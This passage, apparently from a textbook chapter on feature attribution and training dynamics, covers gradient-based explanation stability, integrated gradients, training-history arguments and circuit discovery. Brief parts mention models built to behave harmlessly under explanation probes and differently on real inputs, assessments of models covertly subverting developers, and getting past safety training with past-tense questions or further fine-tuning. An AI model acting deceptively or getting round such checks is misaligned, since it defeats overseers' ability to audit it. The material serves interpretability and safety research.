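The instability has a geometric explanation. Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it greatly changes the gradient's direction without changing the output. For f = x₁² + x₂², the surfaces are circles. A step of 0.1 turns the gradient by about 6 degrees on a circle of radius 1, and by about 57 degrees on a circle of radius 0.1.

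Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound for softplus networks, under some technical conditions. If we scale the gradient to length 1, then

change in the scaled gradient ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface

The largest curvature is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights. In a ReLU network, the surfaces have corners where the curvature is infinite, so the bound sets no finite limit. Two inputs can also be close in a straight line but far apart along a folded surface.

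Attributions become less stable when the input has many features. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a model f = g(w · x), where x is the input, w is a list of weights and g is a curved function. If every feature moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · x changes by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. This sum tends to grow with the number of features even if the overall length of w stays fixed, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one. In this simple model, the changes affect the size of the gradient but not the relative scores, so it illustrates the effect of having many features but does not fully explain the attacks. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that attributions were harder to disturb for the small images of the CIFAR-10 collection, which have fewer features.

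### When integrated gradients jumps

The strict version of stability, in which the attributions for two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most K × d, is called the Lipschitz property. Lundstrom and colleagues show that integrated gradients may lack it when the model has kinks. Their example is f = |x₁ − x₂|, which a network can compute with two ReLUs. With the baseline (0, 0), it gives:

| Input | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
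|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | 0.01 | −1 | 1.01 |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 |

The inputs are 0.02 apart and have the same output, but both scores change sign. Moving the inputs closer to (1, 1) doesn't shrink the jump in x₁'s score, so no K is large enough.

The jump occurs because the two lines from the baseline run along opposite sides of the kink for their whole length. If a line merely crosses a kink, a small change to the input moves the crossing point slightly, and the scores change gradually. The gradient can jump whenever the input itself crosses a kink. This difference probably helps explain why integrated gradients was harder to manipulate in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments.

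For smooth models there is a guarantee. Suppose that the slope with respect to feature i is never larger than M in absolute value, and that the gradients at two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most L × d. Then the score of feature i is Lipschitz with

K = M + ½ × L × (range of feature i)

The first term accounts for the change in the feature's distance from the baseline, and the second for the change in the slopes along the line. The ½ appears because the points on the line move on average half as far as the input.

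### Shifting every input by the same amount

Suppose the lender starts recording card use as the difference from 50 per cent, and adjusts the model's constant term so that every applicant's score and decision stay the same. The applicant's value is now 0.4 instead of 0.9. In the four-weight model, where card use has a weight of 2, slope times value falls from 1.8 to 0.8.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks on handwritten digits. One network received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The researchers adjusted the biases in the second network's first layer so that both networks had the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images. They argued that the attributions should also match, a requirement they call input invariance.

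The gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input failed the test, as did the version of layer-wise relevance propagation tested. Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a black image as the baseline. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged.

The result for integrated gradients reflects the choice of baseline more than the method. Zero means black in the first network's encoding and white in the second's, so the zero baseline compares the digit with a black image in one case and a white image in the other. Affine scale invariance keeps the scores the same if the baseline shifts with the input. In the lender's case, the average applicant's card use becomes −0.1, and the attribution is still 2 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 1.

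Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the network's biases to cancel its effect. The checkerboard then appeared in the maps from integrated gradients, even with a uniform black baseline. But the same shift turns the original black image into the checkerboard, and using that as the baseline would have removed the pattern from the maps. The shift test is therefore good at detecting a baseline that has lost its meaning, which can easily happen when software rescales data automatically. Passing the test is weak evidence of a method's quality, since guided backpropagation passes even though it is largely insensitive to the weights of a network's upper layers.

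### Random sampling

LIME's scores can change between runs on the same model and input, because each run creates a new set of altered copies. With a wide kernel, a segment's coefficient is close to the average output over the copies that keep the segment minus the average over those that hide it, and each group contains about half of the copies. With n copies and a standard deviation of s in each group's outputs, the coefficient has a standard error of about 2s/√n. For the default 1,000 copies and s = 0.3, this is about 0.02, so two segments whose true coefficients are 0.10 and 0.11 will often swap places in the ranking. With 100 copies, the standard error rises to 0.06.

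Halving the error takes four times as many copies. Fixing the random seed makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate, so it can hide the error from anyone who checks by rerunning the software. It is better to run the method several times with different seeds and report how much the scores vary.

Sampling also makes deception possible, because a developer can build a model that behaves harmlessly on the artificial inputs that perturbation methods use and differently on real ones.

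### Equally accurate models

Retraining a model can also change its attributions, as the middle ranks in Lin and Wang's credit models showed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, so some variation of this kind is unavoidable. Here, "complete" means that the ranking places one feature above the other in every pair, not that the scores add up to the change in output. The proof uses the Rashomon property, which means that there are equally good models that rely on different features.

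Suppose that x₂ is almost a copy of x₁, and that training may produce either a model that relies on x₁ or an equally accurate one that relies on x₂. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it isn't stable across training runs. A ranking that always puts x₁ first is unfaithful to the second model, and one that leaves them tied isn't complete. This shows that faithfulness, stability and completeness are inconsistent here, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that a list of desirable properties is inconsistent.

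The paper's remedy, DASH, averages attributions over M separately trained models. The variance falls in proportion to 1/M, and correlated features get similar scores, so the method does not rank them against each other. This suits a scientist who wants to know which groups of measurements carry information, but it is less useful to a refused loan applicant, who needs to know about the one model the lender used.

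Explanations can also differ because of choices developers make before training. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) compares classifiers that use different measures of distance between the same data points. Explanations obtained with one measure may not hold for another, even when the classifiers perform similarly, so the paper recommends that researchers report which measure they used.

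### Making attributions more stable

The remedy that requires the least computation is to smooth the explanation and leave the model unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the attribution on a copy of the network in which softplus, with a β of around 1, replaces every ReLU. This largely restored the original maps of manipulated images. SmoothGrad protected the maps about as well, but it typically needs 10 to 50 forward and backward passes, while the softplus method needs one of each. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed method directly, but with much less success. The attribution is less faithful to the model, however, because it describes a smoother function than the one that makes the decisions.

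Another approach is to train a model whose gradients vary less. Each step of adversarial training alters the training images, within a small limit, to raise the loss as much as possible, then updates the weights on the altered images. Bhusal and colleagues found that this made attribution maps more stable to random noise in the input. But the maps became less stable by another measure, relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's outputs.

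To counter this, they added a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and the relative output stability of gradient maps. Lower stability scores are better.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
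| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

With the blur, outputs were more stable than with adversarial training alone, but less stable than the ordinary network's. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on two of the datasets and by almost 30 on the third. Few lenders or hospitals would accept that loss for steadier explanations, though some might want adversarial training anyway to protect against manipulated inputs. Bhusal and colleagues report that faithfulness did not decline, but they measured it with ROAD, a test that Song and colleagues found to favor blurred maps.

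Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose building the explanation into training from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens, so masking a token to measure its effect doesn't produce an unfamiliar input. Every training run also uses the same definition of an absent token, which removes one source of disagreement between runs, but two runs can still learn to rely on different tokens. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

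## Why explaining a trained model is not explaining its training

Retraining a model can change its attributions, but two very different training runs can also produce the same function. When they do, integrated gradients gives both models the same scores for every input and baseline, because it satisfies implementation invariance, so nobody can tell from the scores which run took place.

### Two ways to learn the same function

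Model A has one weight, and model B multiplies two:

A: f = w × x

B: f = u × v × x

Both learn from a single example, with input x = 1 and target output 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(1 − f)². Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so time t stands for the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

Model A's weight changes at the rate

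dw/dt = 1 − w

If w starts at 0, then w = 1 − e^(−t). The model learns fastest at the start, when its error is largest, and w reaches half its final value at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

In model B, the slope of the output with respect to u is v, and the slope with respect to v is u. Two small weights therefore hold each other back. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product p = uv changes at the rate

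dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

When p is close to 0, this rate is also close to 0, however large the error is. So the output stays nearly flat for a while and then rises steeply. If the product starts at p₀, it reaches one half at t = ½ ln((1 − p₀)/p₀).

| Share of final value | A, from 0 | B, from 0.01 | B, from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

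In the slowest run, the output has reached only 1 per cent of its final value at t = 4.6, which is two thirds of the time it takes to reach half that value. An observer could easily conclude before then that the model was learning nothing.

All three runs converge to f = x, so integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1 at x = 1 for each. With only one feature, completeness alone guarantees this score, but the argument holds for any number of features. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + 0.5x₂, where the two features vary independently around zero with a variance of 1. Model A now has one weight per feature. Model B has a pair of weights per feature, and the product of each pair starts at 0.01. Model A gets halfway to both final weights at t = 0.69, while model B gets halfway on x₁ at t = 2.3 and on x₂ at t = 3.9. The final attributions at (1, 1) are 1 and 0.5 for both models,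 so they don't show that B learned to use x₁ first. That order can be informative about the task. Barez and colleagues cite early work in which networks tended to learn the strongest patterns in the data first.

The same reasoning applies to every exact method that uses only the model's outputs or gradients, such as Shapley values with a fixed value function. Real training runs rarely end in exactly the same function. When two runs have different attributions, this shows that they ended in different functions, but not how training produced either one.

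### What the final weights retain

Some methods use the network's internals. DeepLIFT can give different scores to networks that compute the same function, and researchers can distinguish model A from model B by reading the weights directly. But both runs of model B end with u = v = 1, so even the final weights don't show how long the plateau lasted.

A model's final weights can retain some information about its starting weights. In model B, u² and v² always grow at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes. If u starts at 0.2 and v at 0.05, they end at about 1.009 and 0.991, and their squares still differ by 0.0375. Someone who knew the training rule could use this difference to find a curve of possible starting points, but not the actual one. How much of its history a larger network retains can't be determined from the invariance argument and has to be tested by experiment.

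The weights also affect what happens if training continues. Suppose a developer changes the target output from 1 to 2 after both models have converged. A's output initially rises at a rate of 1 and B's at a rate of 2, because both of B's weights change. Two models with the same function are therefore interchangeable only while their weights stay fixed. But anyone with the current weights and the training rule can calculate these rates without knowing the models' training history.

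### Saphra's evolutionary argument

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, coined the term "interpretability creationism" for methods that examine only a model's final state. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) compares them to biology before Darwin. Europeans once thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was showing hospitality to an honored guest. Because they did not consider how the cuckoo's behavior evolved, they had trouble seeing that the cuckoo was exploiting the other bird.

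Researchers who find a neat structure in a finished network may make the same kind of mistake by assuming it is there because the model uses it. Saphra lists other possible origins. The structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have lost its function during training, or it may be a side effect that never had one. Structures can also depend on others that formed earlier, or compete with them.

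In one example from her own research, her coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters that generalized in different ways. The team suspected that each run was trapped in one of several basins, separate regions of low loss. But one cluster could also have been slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. The finished models fit both explanations, so the team examined checkpoints from during training. Models near the center of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued, which supported the idea of a trap, although some other models escaped to the better cluster.

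In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra addresses the common reply that researchers can establish causes in a finished model by editing it. On this view, if switching off a neuron makes a model worse at French, the neuron must matter for French. Saphra answers that the neuron may simply interact strongly with the rest of the model, so disturbing it causes many kinds of damage. She suggests checking whether a structure and the ability it supposedly provides appear at the same time in training.

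Such timing is useful evidence, but a third development could produce both the structure and the ability. Saphra stresses that causal claims require interventions, just as biologists studying antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. She also accepts that some claims need no training history, such as the claim that a certain neuron activates when a certain property is present. She proposes only that researchers who analyze a finished model repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints.

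### Selective neurons

The best-known case for this approach concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class, such as cats. It is tempting to conclude that the network recognizes cats by means of its cat neurons. Researchers measure selectivity with an index:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and b is its average activation for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

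Earlier experiments had cast doubt on the importance of these neurons, because removing them from trained networks often did little harm. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that removing a neuron shows how a network performs without a part that was present throughout training, but not whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. The test can also miss redundant neurons, just as occlusion gives both features of max(x₁, x₂) a score of zero when they are equal.

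Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that penalized or rewarded average selectivity. On the image collection Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty reduced the average selectivity of a ResNet18 network from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and gave the same accuracy as no penalty. Two other networks, trained on CIFAR-10, did not improve, but they could lose most of their selectivity with little or no drop in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered the accuracy of all three networks.

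These results did not explain why networks learn selective neurons at all. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a larger network, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in every layer during the first epoch. Within a few epochs it fell in the early and middle layers, but it stayed high in the last group of layers, where separating the classes still depended on it.

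Ranadive and colleagues then strongly penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different points in training. When the penalty applied from the beginning, accuracy was lower throughout training. When it began after the first epoch or later, the network did almost as well as one without a penalty. They conclude that the selective neurons in these layers of a trained network are left over from an early phase in which they were useful. They suggest that a newly initialized network is almost linear, so later layers can reuse class information from earlier ones as a crude shortcut, but they don't know how this helps the rest of training.

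The evidence that the network doesn't need these neurons later in training is stronger than the evidence that it needs them early on. When the researchers removed the penalty after the first few epochs, the network recovered, though it took more than 20 epochs. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also did serious harm, so some of the penalty's damage may be what any large disturbance at that stage would cause. At every epoch, removing random neurons from the early and middle layers hurt accuracy more than removing the most selective ones.

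Advocates of studying training sometimes overstate this case. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that performance improves if we prevent selective neurons from developing, and Biderman and colleagues write that such neurons damage performance. But Leavitt and Morcos found that suppressing selectivity improved one network out of three, and Ranadive and colleagues found that suppressing it from the start made the network worse. Tests on finished networks had also raised the first doubts about whether these neurons matter. The training experiments corrected interpretations of finished networks more narrowly, by showing that a network can learn a feature early and keep traces of it that it no longer needs.

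All of these networks classify images, and language models may differ. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses recent work by the company Goodfire that found individual neurons in transformers are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. But a neuron can be easy to interpret whether or not the model needed to learn it, so this finding doesn't show whether language models differ.

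### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman, Saphra and their colleagues turn the argument into a research agenda for the whole field. They object to the habit they call "fix it in post", after the film industry's practice of leaving mistakes for the editing room. When the image generator DALL-E 2 responded to prompts like "CEO" mostly with white men, OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more diverse, but the model's bias remained. An accurate attribution for one of the new pictures might give most of the credit to the added word, which would explain the picture but not why the model had associated the job with white men.

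They propose to judge progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

- Predict: forecast a property of the model before training ends, and ideally before it begins.
- Intervene: notice that training is heading towards a bad result, and redirect it while it is still running.
- Design: choose the desired properties first, then construct a training procedure that reliably produces them.

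In the two-weight model, a theory provides all three. The equation for p predicts that each tenfold reduction in the starting product delays the halfway point by about 1.15. Someone who sees a flat curve can use the equation to decide whether to wait or to increase the weights. Someone who wants the model to learn within a given time can calculate the starting product it needs.

For large models, the clearest success so far is in predicting the final loss. Researchers can use scaling laws to do this quite accurately from the model's size and the amount of computing. Predicting other properties is harder, and training a model to have a chosen property is harder still. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as official employment statistics do. Matching the share of women in the training images to those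 statistics doesn't achieve this, and no known training method does.

Other work has made some progress on design. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with three language models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on differently filtered data. The filtering removed knowledge that the researchers used as a stand-in for dangerous biological expertise.

The three abilities are signs of understanding but don't guarantee it. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training recipe by trial and error, without knowing why either works.

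### Does history matter if the function is the same?

A critic can accept the two-model example and still object that a model's history seems irrelevant if we care about what it does now. Models A and B give the same output for every input, so they will make the same mistakes and treat the same people unfairly. Once we know the function, learning that only one model plateaued during training cannot change any prediction about their outputs.

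Once a model's weights are fixed, the model determines its own outputs, so any account of its training that conflicts with those outputs must be wrong.

Nobody knows what a large network outputs for every possible input. People can run it on only a limited number of inputs, and knowing how it was trained can help them choose which to try. Anyone who knew that Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier had seen wolves only in snow would suspect that it relied on the snow, and would run it on a picture of a husky in snow to confirm or refute this. A tester with enough varied photographs could find the same fault without knowing anything about the training data.

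Training history also helps predict what future models will do. A lender that retrains its model every year can study this year's function closely and still not know whether next year's model will rely on postcode. Biderman and colleagues similarly argue that an account of a training process can apply to every model the process produces. But such an account requires evidence from more than one run, because a detailed history of a single run may describe accidents of its random seed.

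### Decisions that need their own explanation

Someone appealing a loan refusal needs to know which factors counted in that decision. The lender may know which past loans gave postcode its weight without knowing whether postcode mattered for this applicant. If the applicant's postcode has the same default rate as the baseline, its contribution in the four-weight model is zero, however the model learned that weight. So a study of training can't replace an explanation of the decision, or vice versa.

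Some audits do investigate training. Anthropic ran an exercise in which one team trained a language model with a known defect and gave it to four other teams, along with a sample of its training data. Those teams had to find the root cause of one of the 52 bad behaviors the model had learned.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. The first claim is that training did not give models an incentive to do so. Perfect behavior in every test can't establish this, because training might have rewarded subversion without the model learning it. Apollo will therefore receive selected checkpoints and training data. The other three claims concern how models behave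 in tests and in use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Outside researchers can seldom investigate such questions. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that give researchers some access to a model's internals rarely share checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

### Can engineering and safety proceed without a theory of training?

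The invariance argument proves that attributions leave a question about training open, but not that researchers should spend time on that question. Biderman and colleagues think researchers should, and they respond to several people who might disagree.

Biderman and colleagues don't dispute that AI has improved enormously through experiments, benchmarks and repairs, without a theory of why training works. But they argue that this success is fragile, because a repair that works on one model may fail on the next or at a larger scale. They also reject the claim that training is too complex or too random for a theory, since physicists and geneticists have built good statistical theories of random processes, and scaling laws already provide useful predictions. Finally, they consider leaving research to AI systems, which could find better training methods without any person understanding them.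 They think this would produce better models faster, but leave the models' failures just as mysterious.

The most pressing objection concerns safety. Developers are releasing models now, and a theory of training may take many years. In the meantime, a monitor that catches a harmful action is useful even if nobody knows how the model acquired the tendency to take it. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term measures are often necessary, but they blame recurring failures on the habit of fixing models after training. For instance, people can get around safety training by asking a forbidden question in the past tense, or weaken it by training the model further on harmless data. These failures show that the fixes are brittle, but researchers would still have to test, case by case, whether changes earlier in training would hold up better.

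Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards near-term work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's team, announces a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need ways to inspect that reasoning inside the model.

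Both teams are moving away from complete descriptions of finished networks, so their decisions aren't evidence against studying training in particular. Lindsey also wants interpretability research to find the root causes of misaligned behavior and help anticipate how training will shape future models. Anthropic's near-term agenda therefore includes studying at least some of the history of training.

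Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares the analysis of finished models to an autopsy, which comes too late to save the patient. He wants developers to watch for early signs of unsafe behavior during training and intervene before it forms. But developers can also examine a finished model before release, when its faults have not yet harmed any users. How much they gain by looking earlier depends on whether the warning signs are reliable and whether correcting a run costs less than repairing or discarding the finished model. Both will probably vary by behavior.

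## Repeating attribution at successive checkpoints

The simplest way to connect the two questions is to compute the same attribution at several checkpoints and compare the results. Models A and B from the previous section both learn f = x₁ + 0.5x₂. Their attributions differ during training but end up the same. The table shows these attributions for x₁ and x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0).

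| Time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86, 0.43 | 0.36, 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98, 0.49 | 0.97, 0.26 |
| 8 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.49 |

The series shows that model B learns x₁ well before x₂, but not why.

### Explanation drift during fine-tuning

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, applied this idea to fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on a particular task. The study fine-tuned two small models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on two tasks. In SST-2 the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question. After each of the five epochs in a run, Dhayalkar computed gradient times input for the tokens of the same 500 validation examples. The paper's definitions would also work with integrated gradients, but its experiments don't use it.

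Explanation drift measures how much these scores change from one epoch to the next:

1. Take the absolute value of each token's score and divide by the total, so that the scores for an example add up to 1.
2. For each example, compute Spearman's rank correlation between the scores at epochs t − 1 and t, and subtract it from 1.
3. Average the results over all examples to get the drift Dₜ.

Drift is 0 if the tokens keep the same order of importance, and about 1 if the two orders are unrelated. The reasoning stabilization point is the first epoch t at which the average of Dₜ and Dₜ₊₁ is no higher than the median drift over the whole run.

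Dhayalkar trained each combination of model and task with three random seeds, and the stabilization point was epoch 3 in all 12 runs. Mean accuracy at that point was 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points below its peak. Dhayalkar concludes that explanations settle early and that accuracy changes only slightly afterwards.

The agreement between runs follows from how the stabilization point is defined. Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If they fall steadily, their median is halfway between D₃ and D₄, which is the average that the rule computes at epoch 3. The average at epoch 2 is higher, so the stabilization point is always epoch 3. The result therefore shows that drift fell, but not that it became small. A run with drifts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 has the same stabilization point as one with drifts of 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.04, even though the first run's explanations are still changing a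 great deal.

Drift can also miss real changes. In models A and B, x₁ ranks first at every checkpoint in the table, so the drift between those checkpoints is zero for both, even though B learns its features one after the other. Because the first step discards the signs, a word that switches from evidence for a label to evidence against it may also cause no drift.

### Shortcuts that accuracy does not reveal

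In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a shortcut to the training data. Each training example had an 80 per cent chance of starting with an artificial marker that matched its label. The validation examples had no markers. The table compares peak validation accuracy in these runs and the ordinary ones.

| | Ordinary training | Training with markers |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 91.2% | 89.9% |
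| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.4% | 88.8% |

Dhayalkar also measured the marker's share of the total attribution on 200 marked training examples. This share peaked near epoch 3. A developer who saw only the right-hand column would have little reason to suspect a shortcut, and if the shortcut occurred naturally, there would be no left-hand column for comparison. Here the attributions provide information that accuracy alone does not.

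However, the evidence comes from the marker's share, not from drift, which Dhayalkar computed on examples without markers. Measuring that share requires knowing which token to watch. The study also reports no test on examples with the wrong marker, which would show how much the predictions depended on the marker.

Dhayalkar suggests using the stabilization point to select checkpoints. That would have been a poor rule in this experiment, because the marker's share of the attribution was near its highest at that point. Attributions can be stable because the model has come to rely on a shortcut.

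### Scoring internal connections

Attributions to words don't show which parts of the model process those words. In a transformer, each attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens in different ways. MLPs, small networks between the attention layers, process each token's vector separately. The output of each head or MLP can reach every later one, and researchers call each of these connections an edge. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a set of edges that together carry out a task.

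Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted integrated gradients to find circuits. Suppose the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". The most direct test of an edge is activation patching. We run the model on this sentence, but give one edge the value it would have for "The key on the cabinet", and measure how much the preference for "are" falls. Testing every edge this way is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each edge's change in value by the slope of the preference with respect to that value, but it fails when the slope at the original sentence is zero, which is the saturation problem again.

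Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over m points between the two sentences:

score of edge u → v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v), computed at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of component u for the original and the altered sentence, e and e′ are the two sentences' token vectors, and L is the negative of the task measure. The altered sentence replaces the black image or zero vector as the baseline. An edge that carries the same value for both sentences scores zero, so the circuit covers only what distinguishes plural from singular. Hanna and colleagues found that five points were enough.

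To select a circuit, they start from the model's output. At each step, they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit. Using absolute scores lets the circuit include edges that work against the right answer. After a chosen number of steps, they remove components that receive no input.

They then test the circuit by running the original sentence with every other edge set to its value for the altered sentence:

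faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on altered input) / (full model's score − score on altered input)

In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Its score is the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. The model scores 0.81 on the original inputs and −0.46 on altered ones, so a circuit that scores 0.62 would have a faithfulness of 0.85.

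EAP-IG loses one advantage of integrated gradients, because internal values don't move in a straight line when the input does. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, prove that EAP-IG can rank connections in the wrong order. For example, let the output be y² + 0.8x, where y = x² is an internal value and x rises from 0 to 1. The first branch contributes 1 to the output and the second 0.8. But EAP-IG multiplies the total change in y, which is 1, by the output's average slope with respect to y. That slope is 2y, which averages ⅔ over evenly spaced values of x, so the first branch scores only ⅔ and ranks second. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the slope at each point by the change in y there and add up the results, which gives the correct score of 1.

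### The same algorithm in different components

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits at 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance using at most 5 per cent of the model's edges. The four tasks were making verbs agree with their subjects, choosing a later year, matching a pronoun to a name, and indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Circuits from the earliest checkpoints mean little, because the models can't do the tasks yet.

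Individual heads changed roles during training. In the model with 160 million weights, one head in layer 4 began copying the correct name after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, in layer 5, did the most to raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took it up. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable.

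To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished model identifies the indirect object. It does so in three steps:

1. Some heads detect the repeated name.
2. Other heads use this information to direct attention away from that name.
3. A last group copies the remaining name or lowers the probability of the repeated one.

For each step, they measured the effect of disabling the relevant heads as a share of the effect of disabling everything that could influence that step. This share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. Once the circuit had formed, the share did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles, in any model with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

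This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast the components that carry it out. Biderman and colleagues infer that a claim about what one neuron does is at the wrong level of description, although Tigges and colleagues followed attention heads and MLPs, not neurons. The evidence for a stable algorithm comes from one simple task in one family of models. The three ratios also derive from the finished model, so they can show that its algorithm was already in use earlier, but would not reveal a second algorithm that accounted for the rest of the performance.

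The circuits themselves were less stable. Components entered and left them throughout training, more often in the smaller models, and the pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training.

### Change in the model or noise in the method?

Some of these changes may come from the method. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested EAP-IG on models that did not change. They drew 100 random samples from each set of examples and ran EAP-IG on each sample to find a circuit. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges in both by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. If two circuits have 100 edges each, an overlap of 0.56 means that about 28 edges in each are missing from the other.

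The settings mattered even more. On one model with 1 billion weights, combining scores and replacing edge values differently gave a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.09.

Part of the variation is real. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the effect still varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. The standard deviation often exceeded the mean with edge attribution patching. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses almost completely different circuits for two groups of sentence patterns in the verb agreement task. A circuit averaged over both groups could therefore change between checkpoints just because one group's scores grew, even if neither group's circuit changed.

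A researcher can measure the noise by resampling the examples at each checkpoint. A change between checkpoints is convincing only if it exceeds the variation within each one. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 100 resamples and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. The variant by Wu and colleagues produced circuits at least as consistent under resampling as EAP-IG's.

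Overlap is also an imperfect measure of whether two circuits work alike. Hanna and colleagues describe a circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the components in a hand-made reference circuit but had a faithfulness of zero. A more informative test would be whether a circuit found at one checkpoint still performs the task at another.

Other controls help detect errors that resampling does not remove. Biderman and colleagues recommend comparing results with those from the model's random initialization, which Pythia provides as its first checkpoint. This is a version of the earlier randomization test. Using several methods helps if they work differently, as activation patching and EAP-IG do. The strictest test uses models with known answers. Researchers could set the weights of a series of networks by hand so that the mechanism changes at one known step, then check that the method detects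 a change only at that step. Dhayalkar's marker provides a weaker version of this test because we know that training encouraged the shortcut, but not how much each checkpoint relied on it.

### Matching features over time

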